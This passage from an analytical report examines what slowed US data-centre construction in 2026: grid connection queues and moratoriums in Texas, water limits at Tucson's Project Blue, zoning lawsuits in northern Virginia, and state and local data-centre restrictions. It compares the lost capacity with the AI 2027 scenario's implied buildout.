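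The owners also expected electricity before 2028. Stack said its agreement with the utility included new power through 2027. Digital Realty was trying to get the rest of its 48 MW by the end of 2025, and it isn't clear whether it succeeded. In June 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *The other anti-data center movement* still described new data centres in Silicon Valley as empty because of long waits for grid power. The wider area also needs new high-voltage lines. Two projects due in December 2028 will add about 2,000 MW of transmission capacity, according to T&D World's *The City of San Jose Approves Agreement to Construct Electric Transmission Infrastructure*.

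Together the two buildings would supply 96 MW, less than 0.4% of the 27 GW that AI 2027's figures imply for the United States in 2027. They are meant for customers who need computers nearby for fast responses, whereas the largest AI campuses can be built wherever power is available. Santa Clara is therefore better evidence of how a grid connection can go wrong than of how much AI capacity is missing.

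### How a grid connection works

A large data centre can overload power lines or make the grid unstable, so the utility has to study these risks before connecting it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, explains the process in detail in *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). The process applies to customers that want 75 MW or more.

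1. **Request.** The developer tells the local utility how much power it wants, and by when, and pays a fee. It also submits a schedule for increasing its demand in stages.
2. **Study.** The utility models the grid with the new load on it. Engineers check whether lines would overload, whether the system would stay stable after a fault, and whether protective equipment could handle a short circuit.
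3. **Agreement.** The developer signs a contract, puts up financial security and tells the utility to start building.
4. **Construction.** The utility builds the substation and lines that the data centre needs, along with any upgrades elsewhere on the network.
5. **Energising.** ERCOT confirms that the developer has met every condition, and the site starts to draw power.

Silicon Valley Power already has agreements with both Santa Clara developers. They are waiting for construction, mostly on the wider network.

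Under its current rules, ERCOT takes at most 40 working days to review a utility's study, not counting the time the utility needs to do the study and answer questions. The bigger risk is that the utility may have to redo its calculations when another developer nearby commits first, because a single project can ask for 1 GW or more. ERCOT's chief executive, Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, told the Texas Senate in April that repeated restudies could add years.

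Utilities are also short of people to do the studies. Requests from data centres and other very large customers in northern California have grown from one or two gigawatts to more than ten. Chelle Izzi of Pacific Gas and Electric, the region's main utility, said in Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026) that the company can't hire transmission planners fast enough. Data centre projects can attract electricians from other building work, but utilities have no similar pool of planners to hire from.

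Equipment adds to the wait. The 12 to 18 months given earlier is for the data centre's own transformers and switchgear, and the larger transformers in a utility substation may take longer. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists equipment shortages among the threats to even the biggest technology companies' projects.

A utility that orders equipment only after the final agreement adds the whole lead time to the months already spent on studies. Rules that Texas proposed in March would let developers pay for significant equipment under an earlier, intermediate agreement. This could save a year or more, but the developer might pay for the equipment and then not get a connection.

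### Reported waits

Estimates of the wait range from three years to ten, mainly because they measure different things:

| Wait | Place | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Most of the United States | Usual lead time for electricity, according to Digital Realty |
| 4 years | United States | Average wait for power, according to the property firm JLL |
| Up to 7 years | Northern Virginia | The slowest connections for large data centres, according to the utility Dominion |
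| 9 years | Santa Clara | Digital Realty's 2019 application to the end of the utility's upgrade in 2028 |
| 10 years | United States | Permits for power lines and grid connections for power stations, according to IFP |

The nine years include constructing the building, and Digital Realty hopes to have full power sooner. IFP's ten-year figure is about electricity supply, so it affects data centres only indirectly.

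The longest waits are in crowded markets, and developers who can build elsewhere do so. Andrew Batson of JLL told the Los Angeles Times that neighbouring states serve almost all of California's demand for data centres. The average wait is therefore more useful than the extremes for estimating national capacity. A developer who wants grid power in mid-2027 and faces a wait of three to four years had to request it between mid-2023 and mid-2024, at least nine months before AI 2027 came out.

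### The Texas queue

Texas received more connection requests than its grid could serve. By late March 2026, ERCOT was tracking about 410 GW of requests from large customers, around 87% of it for data centres. Record demand on the whole Texas grid was then about 85 GW. The queue had grown by 178 GW since the end of 2025, according to *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026).

Most of these data centres will never be built. A request costs little compared with a data centre, and industry experts suspect that companies submit several requests for the same project to see which succeeds, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Developers also filed 198 new requests in the first quarter of 2026, as ERCOT was preparing to change how it studies them.

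ERCOT (2026) published this breakdown in its April newsletter, when the total was 445.8 GW:

| Stage | Gigawatts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT has not received a study | 321 | 72% |
| ERCOT is reviewing the study | 93.7 | 21% |
| Developer has met the contract and payment requirements | 22 | 5% |
| ERCOT has approved energising, but the site isn't running | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Energised | 5.9 | 1.3% |

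ERCOT officials told the board in a presentation that they have only minimal information about many of the requests without a study, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

The last three rows, which total 31 GW, are a much better guide to what Texas might connect in the next few years. Even that could take a while, because the 5.9 GW includes every large customer energised since ERCOT began tracking them in 2022. The figure was 5.3 GW in November 2025, so Texas added only about 0.6 GW in roughly five months.

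The queue reached 474 GW in June, and summer demand set a record of 91 GW on 22 July. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

### How Senate Bill 6 filters the requests

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, partly to separate serious projects from speculative ones. New customers of 75 MW or more must show that they control a site, make financial commitments, disclose any similar requests elsewhere in Texas, and contribute to the cost of their connection. In a severe power shortage, utilities must cut off new large customers that aren't critical, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

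ERCOT is switching from studying projects one at a time to studying them in batches. It plans to study a batch about every six months and reserve capacity for each project, so that a later request can't invalidate the results. To enter the first batch, called Batch Zero, a developer needed an existing study, a computer model of how its site would behave on the grid, and security of $50,000 per megawatt.

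In September ERCOT provisionally sorted the projects, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It excluded 373 projects with a combined demand of 302 GW. It classed another 204 (66 GW) as base load, which means ERCOT considers them sufficiently studied. The remaining 158 (128 GW) need further study in the batch.

Even after this big reduction, the remaining projects add up to 194 GW of requested power, more than twice the record peak. The 128 GW are also too late for AI 2027, because Batch Zero will only allocate capacity for 2028 to 2032.

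The deposit is probably too small to deter the richest companies from filing spare requests. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that a year's delay costs a 100 MW site over $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. The deposit for that site is $5 million. Under the rules proposed in March, a developer who withdrew would get back only 20%, so a spare request would cost $4 million, about as much as three days' delay, plus any study costs. A company that thinks a spare request has even a small chance of saving it several months should file one, unless ERCOT uses the new disclosures to reject duplicates.

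### The governor's pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in ERCOT's connection process. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) said no project could move forward until the audit was complete. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to energise. The audit covers each project's ownership, expected water and power use, tax breaks and effects on its neighbours.

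The pause may not apply to data centres in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, including El Paso, or to those that generate all their own power and never connect, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

On 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was finished. A developer who had planned a gas plant to avoid waiting for the grid could then have to wait for an air permit instead. The regulator resumed normal reviews eight weeks later, on 16 November. The first permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*).

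There was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals, although some people took the return of permits to mean the whole freeze was over. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that 95% of the projects had answered the survey of more than 250 questions. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the utility commission on 17 December.

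The delay to Batch Zero probably won't matter much to a 2027 scenario, because the capacity it allocates was always for 2028 or later. ERCOT had planned to start the study by 2 September and publish results on 9 April 2027. As of August, ERCOT hadn't asked to move the April date, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). If the study started on 17 December and took as long as planned, it would finish in late July.

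The halt to energising is more serious because it can stop a data centre that is almost ready. Six large customers were due for ERCOT's August stability assessment, one of the last checks before energising, and another 17 could have qualified for November's. If those 23 averaged 325 MW, like the base-load projects, they would need about 7.5 GW, more than a quarter of AI 2027's implied American build for 2027. That is a rough upper estimate, since campuses reach full power in stages and some of the 23 may not be data centres. ERCOT asked to keep assessing them during the audit, which should limit the delay.

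The next governor may go further. Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). She has since pledged to impose one herself. It isn't clear whether she would halt only grid connections or construction and air permits as well. A halt to air permits would also stop new off-grid sites, which Abbott's August order may have exempted.

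### Federal orders and PJM

FERC, the federal regulator that is also reviewing Jupiter's pipeline, has little authority over ERCOT because the Texas grid is largely separate from those of other states. In June 2026, FERC opened proceedings on six other grid operators. It can order an operator to change terms it finds unjust or unreasonable.

Each operator has to explain how it studies requests, how it stops data centres from passing their costs on to other customers, and how it treats power plants built next to data centres. FERC also wants operators to consider a class of service for customers that can reduce their demand when asked. All five commissioners supported the orders, so a change in the commission's political balance may not undo them.

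PJM, the largest American grid operator, is one of the six. It covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, and expects total demand to grow by about 40% by 2035, largely because of data centres. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand is highest. Its independent market monitor attributes 46% of the charges from the last four annual auctions to data centres, or $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion.

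Those payments encourage companies to build power stations and keep old ones open, but they don't get a substation built for any particular data centre. The FERC proceedings are also unlikely to speed up many connections in 2027 and matter more for 2028 onwards. The operators' responses were due only in autumn 2026, and FERC has to decide on new terms before utilities can apply them.

### Ways round the queue

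Opening a 100 MW site a day sooner is worth $1.4 million, so developers can justify spending a lot to do it. Such a site costs about $3.8 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. A developer could therefore pay 13% more to open a year sooner and still break even.

Many large customers are choosing to generate their own power. Billo told ERCOT's board in April that new power generation next to large customers had risen markedly since late 2025. The total capacity of gas plants seeking a connection in Texas rose from 61 GW in February to 78 GW in June, according to a second *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), though many of those plants are ordinary power stations. xAI used on-site generation to start running in Memphis within months, but Project Jupiter, which also plans to generate power on site, is waiting for an air permit and a pipeline.

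A data centre could instead be built next to an existing power station, where the plant and its lines are already in place, but Texas has made this harder. Senate Bill 6 requires the utility commission's approval if a new large customer wants to share a connection with a plant registered before September 2025. Without this check, a data centre could take electricity that the rest of the state needs in an emergency.

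Agreeing to use less electricity at peak times could be much cheaper. The grid must meet demand in its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity at other times. Demand in Texas peaked at 66.5 GW in March 2026, almost 25 GW below July's record. Not all of that gap is usable, because power stations often close for maintenance in spring and local lines may still be full.

The cost to the data centre seems small. If the Carnegie estimate applies evenly to every hour, switching off a 100 MW site for 100 hours a year would cost about $5.7 million, just over 1% of the cost of a year's delay. Batteries or backup generators could reduce that cost. Stopping a large training run can waste more time than the outage lasts, but companies could plan for that.

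The main obstacle is that developers need something in return, such as an earlier connection. In April ERCOT separated its rules for flexible customers and those that bring their own generation from the Batch Zero study, so that the rules wouldn't delay it. The emergency cuts under Senate Bill 6 are compulsory, so accepting them doesn't earn a developer a better place in the queue. FERC's proposed class of service could give developers something in return elsewhere in the country, if grid operators adopt it.

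Developers can also buy a site that already has a connection. Marc Lipschultz, co-chief executive of Stack's owner, Blue Owl, told investors in October 2025 that success depended on having secured the right land and power two years earlier. Stack's building in Santa Clara shows that an agreement with a utility does not guarantee electricity. Sites with working connections are also scarce. By late 2025, tenants had already committed to about 74% of the capacity under construction in the United States, according to the property firm CBRE.

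A buyer can't always use the connection as it likes, either. In Texas, changing the type of load or asking for power sooner can trigger a new study. The state's utility commission is now drafting a standard connection contract and has asked whether to forbid developers from transferring it. A ban would make it less profitable to hold a place in the queue just to sell it, but it could also stop a company that is ready to build from taking over a stalled project's connection.

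## Tucson and Prince William County: water and land

A developer who has secured electricity still needs land where local rules allow a data centre and, depending on the cooling system, water. If water is a hard limit anywhere in the United States, it is likely to be one in the desert around Tucson, Arizona. Northern Virginia has more very large data centres than any other market in the world, so it is the obvious place to look for a shortage of land.

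### Project Blue

Project Blue is a 290-acre data center campus near Tucson that became public in summer 2025. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, planned to cool the computers with city water. Officials said that in the long term this would be treated wastewater rather than groundwater. The plan depended on the city annexing the site, but in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against any involvement in the project, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*.

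After the vote, the project had no city water, but it could still use its site, which was outside the city on land that Pima County had agreed to rezone and sell. In December 2025 Beale signed a new agreement with the county, promising to use a closed-loop, air-cooled system and to get its own water rights from the state. The county completed the sale on 24 December. In January 2026 the state gave a company called Bobcat Tucson Water permission to drill wells on the site and pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year, or about 31 million gallons.

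### Trading water for electricity

Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to move outdoors. An evaporative system passes warm water through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. This needs little electricity, but the operator has to keep replacing the lost water. In a closed-loop, air-cooled system, the same water circulates through sealed pipes, and fans blow outside air over them. On hot days the system also has to run compressors, as a household air conditioner does. It uses almost no water after the first fill, but it needs more electricity than an evaporative system.

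The first phase of Beacon Point, energy company Hut 8's campus in Nueces County, Texas, will have 352 MW of IT power. It will use about 10,000 gallons of water a day, mostly for toilets and sinks, compared with "millions of gallons" a day for traditional data centres, according to KRIS 6 News' *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion lease for AI data center campus*. These appear to be the company's own claims, but a simple calculation supports the comparison. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so removing 352 MW by evaporation alone would take about 3.3 million gallons a day.

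| Case | Gallons a day |
|---|---|
| Beacon Point, closed loop | 10,000 |
| The same load, evaporation alone (calculated) | 3.3 million |
| Project Blue, closed loop (Beale's estimate) | 15,000–20,000 |
| The most Project Blue's wells may pump, on average | 86,000 |

A real evaporative system would use less than the calculated figure in cool weather or when some computers were idle, but the gap would still be very large. Project Blue's wells could support evaporative cooling for only about 9 MW of computers, so Beale can't quietly return to that method. The first fill of its closed loop will take one to three million gallons, less than a campus the size of Beacon Point's first phase would evaporate in a day.

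The extra electricity use is harder to estimate. ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward* reports that air cooling often needs more energy, but gives no figure. If air cooling raised facility power from 1.2 to 1.3 times IT power, for example, a campus with a 500 MW grid connection could run 385 MW of computers instead of 417 MW, or about 8% less. This loss matters where power is already the main constraint, and it is largest on hot afternoons, when the grid is busiest. The redesign did not reassure many of Project Blue's opponents, because they were also worried about its electricity use.

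### Did water delay Project Blue?

Crews were clearing the land by spring 2026, but a lack of water for dust control then interrupted their work. In late April, the contractor trucked water to the site from a city supply point. The city manager objected, and the contractor says the city revoked its meter. County inspectors cited the contractor for dust on 8 and 11 May, and Beale paused work while the contractor looked for another water source. In July, a local recycling business also stopped supplying water to the crews after a public backlash, as Cree (2026) reported in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*.

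The wells have since been drilled, and Beale says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). In the spring, Beale had said only that the campus would be operational in 2028.

The Tucson council's refusal seems to have delayed Project Blue by several months at most, judging by another Beale project. Beale showed its plans for a campus in De Soto, Kansas, to the city council there in August 2025, started construction in April 2026 and expects to complete the first phase in 2028, according to KCUR's *De Soto’s data center project doubled in size from initial designs* (2026). That is almost the same schedule as in Tucson, though one comparison can't settle the matter.

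So water changed the design without stopping the project. Beale has since proposed air cooling from the start in nearby Marana, where the town doesn't allow data centres to use its drinking water for cooling. The two sites there cover about 600 acres and would each need 550 to 750 MW, according to KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward*. The council approved the rezoning about three months after the application. SpaceX has also proposed a campus in southern Arizona that would be the state's largest (Migoya, 2026, *SpaceX proposes massive data center in Southern Arizona*), so developers still seem willing to build in the desert.

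### The Digital Gateway

Land was a much bigger obstacle in Prince William County, Virginia. The developers QTS and Compass wanted to build up to 37 data centres there on about 1,760 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. The project, called the Digital Gateway, would have been the largest data-centre campus in the world, and an opponent estimated that it would need 3 to 6 GW of power.

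| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Landowners who want to sell approach members of the county board |
| July 2021 | The board begins to consider changing its long-term land-use plan |
| November 2022 | The board changes the plan |
| December 2023 | The board rezones the land, by four votes to three |
| August 2025 | A trial judge rules that the rezonings are void |
| March 2026 | The Virginia Court of Appeals agrees |
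| April 2026 | The county and Compass drop their appeals |
| July 2026 | QTS drops its appeal and ends the project |

That is five years from the start of the county's planning process, or about five and a half from the landowners' first approach. The county took 29 months to approve the rezonings, and the lawsuits took another 31. More than 90 property owners had been tied to sales contracts since 2022, according to Potomac Local News' *Compass Drops Appeal on Digital Gateway* (2026).

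The case depended on whether the county had properly advertised a public hearing. Virginia law required two notices at least six days apart, and the county's rules required at least five days between the second notice and the hearing. The county planned notices in *The Washington Post* for 28 November and 5 December 2023, before a hearing on 12 December. The newspaper asked the board's clerk to confirm the $7,509.48 order, but she missed the deadline and the first notice never ran.

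The county then placed notices on 2, 5 and 9 December. No pair of them met both rules, because the first two were too close together and the third was too close to the hearing. The public also couldn't see the text of the proposed rezonings until 7 December. One supervisor moved to postpone the hearing until the county had advertised it properly, but the motion failed by five votes to three. The meeting went ahead and lasted 27 hours.

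Residents filed two lawsuits within the 30-day legal deadline. One judge dismissed the first in October 2024 because he blamed the newspaper for the missing notice. Another judge heard evidence in the second, blamed the county, and ruled for the residents. In *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley* (Raphael, 2026), the appeals court unanimously sided with the residents in both cases.

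The developers argued, reasonably, that some of the people suing had known about the hearing and even spoken at it. Raphael replied that attending a hearing excuses only a failure to send that person a letter, not a failure to advertise to the whole county. He accepted that missing a deadline by a single day could undo months of work, but thought that the legislature had chosen this strict rule and that judges had to apply it.

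The Digital Gateway project failed because the developers could no longer win a new vote. The missed advertisement gave opponents grounds to sue, but a county can normally fix such a mistake by advertising again and holding another vote. The chair, Ann Wheeler, had cast the deciding vote weeks before her term ended, and her successor was a critic of data centres. The board unanimously decided to stop defending the rezonings after spending $1.72 million on the case, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026).

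### Why a lawsuit can undo an approval

A local government must follow the steps set by state law to rezone land. If it skips one, a Virginia court may declare the rezoning void from the beginning, which also invalidates any building plans that depend on it. To sue, people must show that they live near the site and would suffer some particular harm, such as noise or a lower property value. In *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), the law firm Williams Mullen concludes that opponents of large projects will often be able to meet this test.

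Virginia's doctrine of vested rights can let an owner who has relied on an approval keep the permitted use even if the approval was void, according to *Court of Appeals Confirms Vested Rights Doctrine in Virginia* by McGuireWoods, which represented developers in the Digital Gateway case. This gives developers a reason to start quickly, but doing so is risky, and the courts barred construction at the Digital Gateway while the appeals continued.

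Many of these lawsuits fail. An Arizona judge rejected a claim that Pima County had hidden the purpose of the Project Blue rezoning. Prince William County also rezoned a smaller site, Devlin Tech Park, in late 2023. Residents sued, but the appeals court upheld the approval in September 2025, and Amazon bought most of the land for $700 million, according to *Amazon Spends $700M on Empty Land in NoVA Primed for Data Centers* (Trombola, 2025). The sale waited almost two years for the courts, so even a lawsuit the developer wins can take longer than constructing a building.

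### The Loudoun agreement

If the zoning allows data centres "by right", county staff must approve any plan that meets the written standards, such as limits on height and noise. If approval is discretionary, the developer needs a rezoning or special exception from elected officials, who can attach conditions or refuse. By-right approval is therefore much more predictable, and it leaves opponents fewer decisions to challenge.

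Neighbouring Loudoun County, which has about 233 data-centre buildings, ended by-right approval in March 2025. It exempted around 21 projects whose developers had already submitted site plans, according to Commercial Observer's *Amazon Pays $195M for NoVA Site, Seeks Data Center Development Approval* (2025).

Amazon bought a 122-acre campus in Loudoun County from George Washington University for $427 million in February 2026. In July it applied to build four data centres there, totalling more than 800,000 square feet. The county's head of economic development had said in March that Amazon would need an exception to build data centres on the site and probably wouldn't get the votes for one. He also said the site lacked the necessary electrical infrastructure, according to WTOP's *Loudoun County will fight to keep Amazon data center off just-sold GW* (2026).

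In October, after owning the land for eight months, Amazon dropped its data centre plan. It agreed to withdraw its application, take no legal action, give the county 25 acres worth about $65 million, and have the rest rezoned for housing and other uses in a district that bars data centres even by special exception (Potomac Local News, *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn*, 2026). Amazon still disagreed with the county about what the law allowed but preferred a deal to expensive litigation, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*.

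Amazon's four buildings would have needed roughly 110 to 220 MW, assuming the same power per square foot as the estimate for the Digital Gateway. That is less than 1% of the 27 GW that AI 2027's figures imply for the United States in 2027. The Digital Gateway's 3 to 6 GW is a much bigger loss, but most of that capacity would have come online in the 2030s. One resident expected construction to take 10 to 15 years, and the slowest grid connections in northern Virginia take seven years.

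### Where land and water are scarce

The country has plenty of land for data centres. Beacon Point covers 525 acres for 1 GW, the Digital Gateway would have used about 300 to 600 acres per gigawatt, and Project Jupiter uses almost 900. At those densities, 27 GW would need 13 to 38 square miles, less than San Francisco covers. If every site used as little water per gigawatt as is projected for Beacon Point, all 27 GW would need less than a million gallons a day, not counting the water that power stations use.

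Land with power and local approval is scarce in the places developers most want to build. Stanley Martin, the housebuilder that sold Devlin Tech Park to Amazon, had assembled the site for $51.3 million in 2021 and 2022, about a fourteenth of the price Amazon paid. Some of the increase reflects the general boom in land prices, but much of it must be the value of the approval. New approvals there are getting harder to get. In July 2026 Prince William County's board unanimously refused a plan for another site, of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

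Developers can move elsewhere, but they then have to start over. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group sees investment moving inland to Texas and the Midwest because of limited power and local opposition, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). If QTS had started again in July 2026 and matched Beale's schedule in Kansas, it would have broken ground in about March 2027 and opened its first buildings in 2029. In a scenario set in 2027, cheap land in other states therefore helps only developers who chose it by about 2025.

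## New York and the November 2026 ballots: local opposition becomes law

A developer who loses in one county can usually start again in another, but a statewide limit removes that option. New York became the first American state with such a limit in July 2026, when it stopped issuing some permits to large data centres. In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one.

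### From local hearings to state law

Residents objected to data centres at local hearings in 2023 but rarely stopped one. Heatmap, a sustainability publication, counted two American projects cancelled because of local opposition that year, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The 25 would have needed at least 4.7 GW, as Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports. Twenty-one of them were cancelled in the second half of the year, according to Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash*.

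Opponents also seem to be winning more often. Nearly 100 projects faced some opposition in 2025, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, and developers cancelled about a quarter of them. In 2026 the share cancelled was about half.

Public opinion also changed quickly. In August 2026, 75% of Americans told Heatmap's pollsters they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from roughly half a year earlier. Support for a general moratorium (a temporary legal halt on new projects) can be much lower. In Oregon, only 36% of voters favoured one, although nearly 75% opposed tax breaks for data centres, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026).

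The first moratoriums were short and local. Officials in Oldham County, Kentucky, advanced a 150-day halt in April 2025, and Apex, North Carolina, moved towards a one-year halt in March 2026, according to Data Center Watch, which the AI intelligence company 10a Labs runs to track local opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began a few weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

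State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine came closest to enacting one, but in April its governor vetoed the bill, LD 307, which would have been the country's first statewide ban. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the capacity planned in Maine at less than 5 MW, so the ban would have stopped very little directly.

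### New York's Executive Order 62

New York has far more data centre development at stake. Developers had asked its grid operator for nearly 12 GW by May 2026, including more than 8 GW requested in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026).

On 4 June the New York state legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres with peak demand of 20 MW or more (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed a separate measure, Executive Order 62, with a threshold of 50 MW. Some news reports give the threshold for the New York pause as 20 MW, but that figure is from the legislature's bill.

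The order directs the state's environment department to stop processing certain discretionary permits, which can include air pollution, wetlands, water and stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). This affects most large projects because they normally need an air permit, at least for their backup generators.

MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists the exceptions. A project can go ahead if the department had accepted its application as complete before the order took effect. The order also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including the state's Empire AI consortium. Towns and counties can still issue their own permits, but a local permit is of little use to a developer who also needs a state one.

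Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, but the text has no fixed deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The pause ends when another state department finishes a study of the whole industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. It is therefore unlikely to end before summer 2027.

The pause comes too late to affect openings in 2027. A developer who applied in June 2026 would normally have waited about a year for permits and built for another 18 to 24 months, opening between late 2028 and mid-2029. A one-year pause moves that to late 2029 or 2030. If New York's queue is as speculative as the one in Texas, much of the 12 GW would never have been built even without the pause.

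### Oregon

Oregon has at least 120 data centres, and possibly 144, depending on the definition. On 8 September Governor Tina Kotek paused new data-centre deals on state land until July 2027. Her office said at the time that the state lacked the authority to impose a general moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026).

A month later Governor Kotek of Oregon achieved much the same result through permits. On 9 October she told environmental regulators to stop issuing air and water permits to new or expanding data centres until July. She also told them to stop processing requests from cities and counties to change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centres. Most hyperscale projects can't go ahead without these permits, even on private land, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). Amazon,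 which has more than a dozen hyperscale data centres in the east of the state, complained that she had acted abruptly and without consulting those affected.

The Oregon pause could become longer. Four state lawmakers plan to propose a three-year moratorium in the session that starts in January 2027, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon* (2026). Even without a new law, a governor who controls the environmental regulator can stop most new projects within days.

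### The ballots of 3 November

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has the most complete count of the November votes, in which voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures across 10 states. The better-known figure of 46 out of 47 comes from the election website Ballotpedia's scorecard of 4 November, which Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026*. It covers all measures decided in 2026, including earlier votes such as one in Port Washington, Wisconsin. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a third count, by Rosebud Consulting, of 44 new restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

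The only exception in all three counts is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects, including data centres.

The measures varied a lot in how much they restrict:

- **Power caps** were the most common type, especially in the Midwest, and the usual limit was 25 MW. That is half of a conventional 50 MW building and about a fiftieth of the Abilene campus.
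- **Size and land rules** limit how big a data centre can be or protect farmland and open land.
- **Approval rules** require a public hearing or a local vote before a large project can go ahead.
- **Incentive rules** change the tax breaks or other terms a town can offer.
- **Moratoriums** stop approvals for a set period, such as 180 days, while officials write new rules.

Javaid (2026) reports in *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures* that some places banned data centres completely, and that voters in another refused to open publicly owned land to them. That place was probably Boulder City, Nevada, since Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists a question there about allowing data centres in part of the Eldorado Valley.

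A 25 MW cap rules out any AI campus large enough to matter to the AI 2027 scenario, but only inside one town. State law often protects projects that already have their approvals, so the immediate effect is on developers who were still looking for a site.

Several Ohio measures reached the ballot only after a court fight. In the village of Ashville, officials approved a deal with the developer EdgeConneX and argued that it was emergency legislation, which would have prevented a public vote. The Ohio Supreme Court rejected that argument, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026), and the county elections board then unanimously allowed the vote.

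A statewide vote in Ohio would matter much more, because the state has over 250 data centres and Meta's Prometheus campus. The group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution to ban new data centres above 25 MW. The amendment failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot, and the group hopes to get it on the 2027 ballot, as Henry (2026) reported in *Data center ban won't be on fall ballot*. More local votes were due elsewhere before the end of 2026.

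Data centres were also an issue in races for office. In Ohio's Senate election, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University warned against attributing any candidate's defeat directly to data centres, because voters were also worried about the cost of living. The ballot measures are better evidence of public opinion on data centres because people were voting on that issue alone.

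### Why the trackers disagree

Several organisations count projects that local opposition has stopped or delayed, and their totals for the same period can differ by a factor of two. Data Center Watch published its own figures for the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives Heatmap's total. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) attributes the lower figure for the third quarter to a tracker called Relae.

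| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

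(Data Center Watch's first report also gave a total of $64 billion, but that was for projects blocked or delayed up to March 2025.)

The two totals differ partly because Data Center Watch includes delayed projects that may still open, while Heatmap counts only cancellations. For the first half of 2026, Data Center Watch's total was $198 billion and Heatmap's was about $130 billion. But in Data Center Watch's first report, only $18 billion of the $64 billion total was for blocked projects. If that share still held, blocked projects made up about $56 billion of its total for the first half of 2026, less than half of Heatmap's figure. In that case, the two must also differ in which projects they include or how they value them.

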